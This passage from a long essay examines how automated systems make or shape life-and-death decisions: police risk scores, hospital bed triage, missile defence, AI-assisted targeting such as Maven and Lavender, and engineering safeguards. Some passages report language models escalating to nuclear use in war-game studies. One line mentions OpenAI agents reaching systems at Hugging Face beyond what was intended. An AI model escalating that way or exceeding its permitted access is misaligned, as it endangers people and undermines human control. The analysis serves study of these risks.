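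Killings are so rare that officers can hardly learn from experience when to distrust the score. The New York Times counted 247 women killed after an assessment, out of about 814,000 victims, or roughly 3 in 10,000. An officer who handled 2,000 cases over a career would see fewer than one killing on average. Nearly every low rating would seem correct to that officer, including those given to women who were in serious danger but survived.

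Nobody has measured whether officers working without VioGén would have protected more of the women who died. The Spanish government credits the system with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%, but courts, laws and support for victims changed over the same years. Officers could do worse without the system, because their training varies and they may take some women less seriously than others. Critics can show that the program misses women in danger, but the deaths alone do not show that it misses more than officers would.

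The Interior Ministry has revised the system several times. In 2019 it added a second scale to identify features associated with killings, because the ordinary scale predicted repeated violence of any kind, which has different warning signs. VioGén 2, introduced in 2025, dropped the negligible rating, making "low" the lowest for an active case. As a result, fewer women should be sent home with almost no protection because of their rating. The change does not make officers more likely to disagree with a score, and it gives them more cases to follow up.

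### A death in Minas Gerais

A dispute over a hospital-bed program in Brazil is about whether doctors could change its score. On 19 May 2026, the state of Minas Gerais replaced SUSFácil, its system for transferring patients between public hospitals, with Core-MG. Two weeks later, Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, went to a hospital in the small town of São João Nepomuceno with what seemed to be gallstones. Spider's Web's *Algorytm uznał, że pacjentka nie potrzebuje OIOM-u. Pięć dni później zmarła* (2026), a Polish account of reporting by the Brazilian broadcaster MG1, describes what followed. She lost feeling in her hands and legs, needed a breathing tube and began to bleed. Her family went to court to speed up a transfer to intensive care. On 6 June a bed became available in Oliveira, about 300 kilometres away. She died a few hours after a private plane took her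 there.

Molina's twin sister, the lawyer Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, says Molina's severity score should have been 10 but the system accepted only 6.8, so patients with scores of 6.9 or 8 went ahead of her. She also says the system did not let anyone raise the score even as new test results went in, and that the doctor at the bedside no longer decides who is seriously ill. Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* reports the health department's reply that it registered Molina immediately and that Core-MG has not fundamentally changed the criteria for care or for finding beds. The department also said it had searched for a bed in other regions and in private hospitals, and that more than 200 doctors supervise the assessments.

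Both sides could be right about the doctors. *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*, published on 19 June by the state government's news agency, Agência Minas, says that the software makes a first classification from data the hospital enters, and that "regulating" doctors, who allocate beds across the state, then reassess every request. In terms of the formula, the doctors who saw Molina deteriorate could notice the error but may have had no power to change her score, while the regulating doctors who had that power had never seen her.

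The second group's workload affects how carefully it can look. Agência Minas reports that daily requests rose from about 2,500 to 4,500. If a third of 200 doctors work on any given day, each has about 67 requests, or one every 11 minutes of a 12-hour shift, not counting reassessments of patients whose condition changes. At a state assembly hearing on 1 July, a regulating doctor complained that he and his colleagues had received too little training and had no part in designing the system, according to *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026), by the local news site Acessa.com. The deputy health secretary, Poliana Lopes, acknowledged that staff with only secondary-level qualifications had done some regulation work, but said that this was not the department's current practice.

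Nobody has established that Core-MG caused Molina's death. That would require showing that the score was wrong, that a correct score would have secured a bed sooner, and that the earlier bed would have saved her. Her death certificate gives septic shock as the cause, and doctors also considered botulism, a rare poisoning that paralyses muscles. AI's role is also unclear. Agência Minas announced in March that AI would support triage and transfers, but its June article mentions only compulsory fields, care protocols and priority indicators, which ordinary fixed rules could produce.

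Patients also died waiting under the old system. In October 2022, a woman with acute leukaemia entered an emergency unit in Juiz de Fora that could not treat her. *Mulher morre esperando leito em UPA de JF e TJMG determina indenização* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the authorities to find her a hospital bed within 24 hours, and that she died in the unit on 6 November, still waiting. The state says that deaths fell by 36% in Core-MG's first month from the same period a year earlier. Agência Minas does not explain which deaths this counts, and prosecutors told the July hearing that they could not get figures such as the number of patients who died waiting for a bed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot check whether the new system is saving lives.

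*Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026) reports that the city of Juiz de Fora sued the state on 9 June, complaining that the state had not properly transferred data from the old system and that over 700 patients had reached the city outside the normal route. The city asked for an investigation of Core-MG's effects on care and costs. At the hearing, Lopes promised to look into the prosecutors' complaints, which included patients being sent to hospitals that were not equipped to treat them. Acessa.com's account of the hearing does not mention Molina. IBTimes UK's *Brazilian Woman Dies After AI Flags Her as Too Low a Priority* says that her family is suing, but Spider's Web and Gizmodo mention only the court request for a faster transfer. None of these outlets reports any official finding about her death.

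### Who answers for a missed error

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human tends to take the blame, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left a confused crew to fly by hand. The Tempe crash largely fits her argument, since the Uber operator pleaded guilty to endangerment while prosecutors declined to charge the company.

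Elish does not claim that operators are never at fault, and there is a practical case for holding them responsible, since reviewers who can never be blamed have less reason to look closely. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft with an imperfect computer aid. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the computer.

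However, accountability can improve only the steps that a reviewer controls. It may make an officer read a file more carefully, but it cannot give a regulating doctor more than 11 minutes or let a bedside doctor change a locked score. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 such policies, Ben Green (2022) argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies assign to them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a bad program. Before an agency relies on human reviewers, he would require it to show evidence that they catch errors.

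Courts can also place responsibility on the institution. In the leukaemia case, the state and the city blamed a shortage of beds and specialists. The state's appeal court ruled in 2026 that neither the shortage nor the division of tasks between them removed their duty to the patient. It ordered them to pay her four children R$35,000 each, though the state and the city can still appeal. The ruling concerned an ignored court order, not software, so it may not decide a case about Core-MG. But the same reasoning would let a family claim against the state without first proving whether the program, a regulating doctor or the lack of beds was at fault.

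Assigning blame to individuals requires more detail. If the regulating doctors saw Molina's worsening results and could have raised her score, they would need to explain why they left it at 6.8. If the software prevented them from raising it, the presence of 200 supervising doctors doesn't answer her sister's complaint. A log of who opened her record, what they saw and whether they tried to change the score would help settle this.

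## Selecting targets and warning of attack

A hospital that is unsure about a patient can usually admit them, and a car can usually slow down. An air defence system often has no such cautious option, because ignoring a real missile can kill the people the system protects, and firing at a friendly aircraft mistaken for a missile can kill its crew. The Patriot, an American system that tracks and shoots down missiles and aircraft, has made both mistakes.

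### The Patriot's two mistakes

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding the area but did not fire. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits government agencies for the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the software kept time.

After the radar first detected an object, the program predicted where it would be a moment later and searched only a small window around that point. If the window was empty, the program treated the first detection as false and dropped it. The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system was switched on, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal. The program stored only 24 bits, which made its value too small by about 0.000000095.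 The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so its time was wrong by

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

By the auditors' calculation, this shifted the search window by 687 metres. The battery looked in the wrong place and found nothing.

The error should have cancelled out, because the program needed only the time between two radar readings. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had improved the time conversion in some parts of the software but not in others, so the program subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

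Israeli users had warned the US Army two weeks before the attack that the system lost accuracy after eight hours. Army officials assumed that nobody ran it for much longer than that. They sent a warning about "very long" running times without saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in about a minute. Safety standards call this kind of failure "dangerous undetected".

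In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot batteries made the opposite error and shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of how it was flying. The Tornado's identification system did not answer the battery's signal, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether they were under attack. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

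The rule for deciding when a car should brake also applies here. If firing on a false alarm kills two people and missing a real attack kills 28, firing is the better choice whenever the probability of a real attack is above 2/30, or about 7%. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had recognised all nine missiles but also mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 13 alarms, four of them for friendly aircraft. Each alarm would have had a 69% chance of being real, so following the rule would have meant firing every time and losing four coalition aircraft.

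A crew needs more information to do better. The board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. If an enemy hardly ever fires a certain type of missile, nearly every alarm for that type is false, and the chance that an alarm is real may fall below 7%.

### How a target reaches a commander

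Commanders planning an attack on a building usually have more time than a Patriot crew. Militaries call the sequence from information to strike the *kill chain*. The New Indian Express describes a simplified version that runs from intelligence through assessment and review to launch, and an error can enter at any stage.

| Stage | What happens | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellites, drones, phones and informants supply data | A building changes its use, or a phone changes hands |
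| Recording | Analysts enter a site or person in a database | A correction goes into a different database |
| Selection | Software or an analyst proposes a target | The software correctly detects a vehicle, but the people in it are civilians |
| Ranking | Software and planners decide what to attack first | A wrong label puts a harmless site near the top |
| Review | Analysts and lawyers check the target | They all rely on the same wrong record |
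| Strike | A commander approves and a crew fires | Civilians arrive after the last check |

An error in target selection apparently led to civilian casualties during an American raid in Syria in October 2019. Special forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, while three men drove past about 300 metres away. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the men were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Image-recognition software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters killed two of the men. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

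The software correctly detected a vehicle, but this didn't establish whether the vehicle carried fighters. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who claim it did, but a rise in civilian deaths after the military introduced Maven does not show that Maven caused the increase, since heavier bombing could have the same effect.

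### Lavender

The best-known claims about software that selects people as targets concern Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Officers had checked a sample and found that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

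A column in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay repeats these figures and takes the error rate to mean that one in ten of the people marked was not a combatant. If so, the list contained about 3,700 such people. But the investigation's 10% also included people with loose links to armed groups, so the figure depends on who counts as a militant. One source said the system's training data labelled some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. A model trained on those labels would treat marking such workers as correct, and a check against the same labels would miss the mistake.

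At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the same job would take more than 6,000 hours. The content of the check matters even more than its length, because confirming that a target is male cannot reveal that Lavender has wrongly marked a male teacher.

In a statement published by the Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were describing what they did in practice, so both accounts of the review could be true if analysts ignored the rules. The accounts of the software are harder to reconcile. Outsiders have not been able to examine Lavender or the sample behind the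 10% figure, so it remains an allegation by people who say they used the system.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September, gives the fullest account of how this happened. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in an internal Pentagon inquiry.

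Sources give different death tolls, but the differences do not affect the explanation of the strike. The Bloomberg investigation gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Santoro gives 165, and *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (Baker, 2026) gives between 175 and 180.

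The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 a wall separated the school from the compound, and the school had its own entrances. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. But the main American database for choosing targets still listed the site as military.

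In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them in a system that had no connection to the target database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst's note without correcting the entry.

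Before the war, planners entered the site and other possible targets into the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps officers choose, rank and assign targets. The school was among the targets it recommended for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

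Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to warn them of old or contradictory information. The officials did not know why. Palantir says that it is not its job to supply the data or find flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software was to blame for the strike.

The Pentagon also had teams that looked for risks to civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their staff by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no member reviewed the school. The officials could not tell whether a review would have caught the mistake.

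The inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but by 23 October the Pentagon had still not published it. That day David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. It said the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding isn't binding, though courts could eventually use it as evidence.

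### Bad data, bad software or bad decisions

Santoro distinguishes faulty information, where a program or a person reasons correctly from something false, from a faulty system, where the program draws a wrong conclusion from true information. His example of a faulty system is a program that learns of one civilian vehicle carrying fighters and then treats every similar vehicle as a target. The two problems need different remedies, because better records cannot stop a program from generalising badly and better testing cannot update an old record. Different people are also responsible, since some maintain the records and others design and approve the system.

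Santoro classes Minab as a case of faulty information. In a June article, published before Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, he argued that a person using the same database would have made the same mistake. That is probably true of someone who read only the database entry, but the analyst who looked at the site in 2019 saw that it had changed. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the pictures used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they were taken in about 2019, after the walls and play markings appeared, so a careful look at them might have revealed a school.

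Whether Maven failed depends on what the military needed it to do. The software followed its specification and organised the records it received, but those records were wrong. If its task was to recommend lawful targets, a recommendation to hit a school was still a failure. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, although nobody has shown that it would have flagged the school.

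Overreliance on AI is also a human failure, since people decided how far to trust the software. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often come to expect such tools to do things that are not in the contracts. Somebody at Central Command should have known what Maven did not check, and should have told its users.

Others blame people more directly. Baker argues that choices people made over many years caused the strike, and that the chatbots that dominated the news coverage had nothing to do with the targeting. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't show that Claude proposed the school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described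 military targeting as a neglected career and said he could hardly find staff for it in 2017.

American rules include an optional process called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence about a target is accurate. A former intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Either the vetting failed, or somebody chose speed over a check designed to catch this kind of error.

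The most direct fix was to connect the analyst's note to the database, which required no AI. However, the wrong entry had existed for years without killing anyone. It became deadly when commanders attacked a long list of targets with little time to check each one. A simple formula shows how the pace matters:

wrong strikes = number of targets × share with wrong records × share of those that reviewers miss

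An invented example shows how AI could contribute to a disaster without making any new error. Suppose that 1% of records are wrong. If a command reviews 100 targets carefully and misses 20% of the wrong ones, it can expect 0.2 wrong strikes. If software lets it process 1,000 targets and the hurried reviewers miss 60% of the wrong ones, it can expect six. Wrong strikes increase thirtyfold while targets increase tenfold, even though the records and the software are no less accurate than before.

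More reviewers would not necessarily have helped. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military label stayed high as it passed from analysts and lawyers to commanders. If they all relied on the same entry, each additional approval did little to confirm the label. One person with a recent photograph or a local map could have been more useful than several who read the same record.

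All of this depends on accounts that outsiders cannot check. The officials may want to shift blame to political leaders or to software, and Palantir has contracts to protect. On the present evidence, the failure began with the wrong record, and decisions about speed and staff allowed that record to reach the launch crews. The evidence that overreliance on Maven changed the outcome is weaker. Bloomberg's account does not show that anyone skipped a specific check on the school because they expected Maven to do it.

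### Five missiles in 1983

A false warning of a nuclear attack could cause far more deaths than any error in choosing a target. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, could not launch anything himself, but his superiors would have had only minutes to respond to his report. He told them it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites' sensors mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

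Petrov later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new warning system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He could not be certain, but a calculation with invented numbers shows that his reasoning was sound. If the chance of an American attack that night was one in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was one in 1,000, an alarm alone would mean about a 9% chance of a real attack. If only one attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, and false alarms typically show only a few, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

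The satellite system raised the alarm, but Petrov knew something about American strategy that its software did not take into account. Like the child protection staff who spotted wrong risk scores, he had information from outside the system. Someone given only a written summary, such as "attack detected, high confidence", would have had less reason to doubt the alarm.

In 2026, unnamed sources told CNN about a smaller near-miss. They said US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot-assisted report wrongly said it carried nuclear weapons materials. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* summarises the story, which remains unconfirmed.

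### War games with language models

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still influence those decisions by summarising intelligence or drafting options, so researchers have tested how the models respond to simulated crises.

In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had models act for invented nations. Most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis with no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Both studies tested models that are now old.

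*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act.

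At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

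Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A hospital or an army that tested a model only without time pressure could therefore get a misleading result. But each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, and Payne acknowledges that other details of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

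The games also encouraged aggression. A side could win by taking territory, and in some scenarios the attacker was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that made concessions would probably have lost. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use very high by historical standards, but historical leaders were not playing a game. Nobody had human experts play by the same rules, and people might also use nuclear weapons freely when nobody can die.

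*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and, in some versions, added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Eight models each answered every version five times, choosing from a fixed list of actions shown in random order.

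In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. This rate averaged 31% when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by up to eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies.

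These figures are easier to reconcile with Payne's 95% than they look. Payne counted games, and the two sides together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. The remaining gap could come from the pressure to win, different models, or a feedback loop between the two sides.

For a real adviser, the instability of the answers may matter more than the average rate. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. An officer who asked such a question once could receive a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, and might never learn that the same model could recommend a non-nuclear option if asked again. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but consistent advice is not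 necessarily sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

This benchmark is also artificial. The models could not ask for more information, consult allies or make a conditional offer. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, partly because experts disagree. A military system with its own instructions and documents could also behave differently from a general model. The studies therefore give reasons to test such a system repeatedly and under time pressure, but their results cannot be used to predict how often it would recommend a nuclear strike.

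### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At their review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an international instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The conference did not approve negotiations on a binding treaty, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted countries to conclude one by the end of 2026.

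About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any member can block them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

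Even a strict treaty might not cover the cases that have caused the most concern. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. A Patriot in automatic mode may meet that definition. Lavender and Maven would not if people approved the strikes, as available accounts suggest. A ban on weapons that attack without human approval would still let an army approve a program's recommendations after spending 20 seconds on each.

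Existing law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take feasible precautions, whatever software they use. The UN mission based its finding about Minab on the duty to verify a target, so it did not need to decide whether Maven or a person had chosen the school.

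## Keeping failures harmless and testing for the dangerous ones

Even when a law requires a person to approve every strike or every dose, that person may not have time to find a mistake nobody foresaw. Engineers therefore also limit in advance how much harm a failure can do. They can do this without knowing what will go wrong, just as a fuse melts when the current is too high, whatever the cause.

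### Limits, monitors and stops

The simplest protection is a limit on what a system may command. Suppose a program calculates insulin doses, but the pump's hardware never delivers more than 10 units at once. If a software error sets the dose at 500 units, the patient gets at most 10. Ten units could still badly harm someone who needs 1, so the limit works better against absurd errors than plausible ones.

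A limit can also block the right response. In Tempe, Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase would have kept the car from slowing much even without the one-second delay.

A *rate limit* restricts how much a system can do in a given time. If a faulty program doses 200 patients an hour and the staff take three hours to notice, 600 patients are exposed to the fault. At 20 patients an hour, only 60 are. Software updates can be limited in a similar way, and CrowdStrike promised to release such files in stages after its faulty update in 2024. A rate limit helps only if somebody eventually notices the fault, because an unnoticed fault still reaches just as many patients, but more slowly.

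An *independent monitor* checks the result and can stop the system, as the beam circuits on the Therac-20 did. It only has to detect a dangerous dose, not calculate the right one, so it can be much simpler than the program it checks, and engineers can test it more thoroughly. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a similar separation for AI agents, in which the model proposes an action and separate software decides whether to permit it. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need independent verification.

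In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy wrote that the harm AI could do was limited to the power people put directly in its control. The attack on Hugging Face weakened that claim, because OpenAI's agents reached systems nobody had meant to open to them. Limits on an agent therefore have to be outside the model, and somebody has to test whether the model can get around them.

### The redesigned 737 MAX

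Boeing used several of these protections when it redesigned MCAS, the software that had pushed the nose down in both 737 MAX crashes. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Used one at a time | Compares both and switches off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much |
| Activations | Repeated while the reading stayed high | One each time the measured angle becomes too steep |
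| Authority | Repeated commands could overpower the pilots | Pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column |

Boeing said the two sensors could disagree by up to 5.5 degrees. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high, so the new comparison would have switched MCAS off before its first command. The other two changes matter if the comparison fails, for instance because both sensors are wrong by the same amount. MCAS could then push the nose down only once, and the pilots would be strong enough to pull it up again.

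A system with two sensors can detect that they disagree but can't tell which one is right. That is enough for MCAS, because pilots can fly the MAX without it. A function that has to keep working needs at least three sensors, so that two can outvote a faulty one.

Even voting can produce a wrong command when a common-cause failure affects most of the sensors. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions after take-off from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. The pilots then switched off some of the computers that processed the sensor data and landed safely.

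### Circuit breakers in markets

A five-second pause helped to end the flash crash of 2010. American markets now have two further protections. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. Trading stops again at 13%, and at 20% the markets close for the day. Individual shares have a moving price band, usually 5% either side of the recent average for large companies. Nobody can trade outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

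The market-wide trading halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

The single-share pauses worked less well on 24 August 2015, when the SEC counted 1,278 of them in 471 shares and funds. Each pause followed its rule, but together they removed information that buyers needed. Many of the funds owned baskets of shares, and while some of those shares were paused, traders could not tell what the funds were worth. Several funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

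In January 2016 China's regulators introduced a 15-minute trading pause after a 5% fall in share prices and closure for the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Because the thresholds were so close together, investors who saw the pause had reason to sell before the closure, which probably sped up the fall. The regulators suspended the rule that evening. An automatic stop can therefore become part of a feedback loop if people can see it coming and lose by waiting.

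### Tasks that cannot simply stop

Markets can pause because nobody dies when trading stops. A *safe state* is a condition, such as being stopped or switched off, in which a failed system can do no further harm. A radiation machine has one because its beam can be switched off, but an aircraft in flight does not. Neither does a ventilator keeping a patient alive, because a person who cannot breathe suffers brain damage within minutes.

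Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it goes to a safe state when something breaks, and *fail-operational* if it can keep working. Fail-operational systems cost more because they need backup parts. A ventilator typically has a battery, alarms and a valve that lets in room air, and staff keep a hand-squeezed bag nearby. The valve helps only patients who can still breathe a little on their own.

Sometimes one function has a safe state even though the whole system has none. The MAX cannot stop in mid-air, but it can switch off MCAS. NHS Blood and Transplant cannot stop allocating livers for long, because a liver on ice lasts only about half a day, but it can switch from the Transplant Benefit Score to a simpler rule.

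It is difficult to make a self-driving car's failures harmless. Stopping is usually safe, but a Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over, and stopped Waymos blocked emergency crews during San Francisco's blackout. A designer who considers one car at a time can easily miss the problems caused by many cars stopping at once.

### What a clean test record can prove

Protections of this kind can also fail, so engineers need to know how often a system fails in use. Suppose that it fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that gives such a record a 5% chance:

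(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The rule applies to reviewers too. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how many planted errors reviewers detect. If a hospital plants 60 and its staff catch them all, the staff could still be missing up to 5% of errors of that kind.

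Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles for n. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far, and doing so without a death would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers.

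Each death during the test increases the miles required. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two, so a fleet with two deaths would need about 578 million miles to support the same claim.

All these figures hold only if the future resembles the test. Car makers change their software often, and strictly speaking each new version starts with no miles of its own. If the current version has driven 50 million miles without a death, the upper bound is 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. An engineer can add the miles of older versions only by assuming that no update made the car more dangerous.

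Road conditions also change, so a driving record from cities without snow provides almost no evidence about driving in snow. The miles are not fully independent either, because cars with the same software can all meet the same problem on the same evening.

Random testing is also an inefficient way to find rare failures. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which researchers searched for disturbances that would make a trained program fail, and found failures that random disturbances would hardly ever have caused. Engineers can work on fixing the failures such a search finds, but they can't put its results into the 3/n formula, because the researchers chose the hardest cases on purpose.

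### Robotaxis against human drivers

The best record of a delegated decision with the power to kill now comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares them with human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
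|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. The counts include crashes that other people caused.

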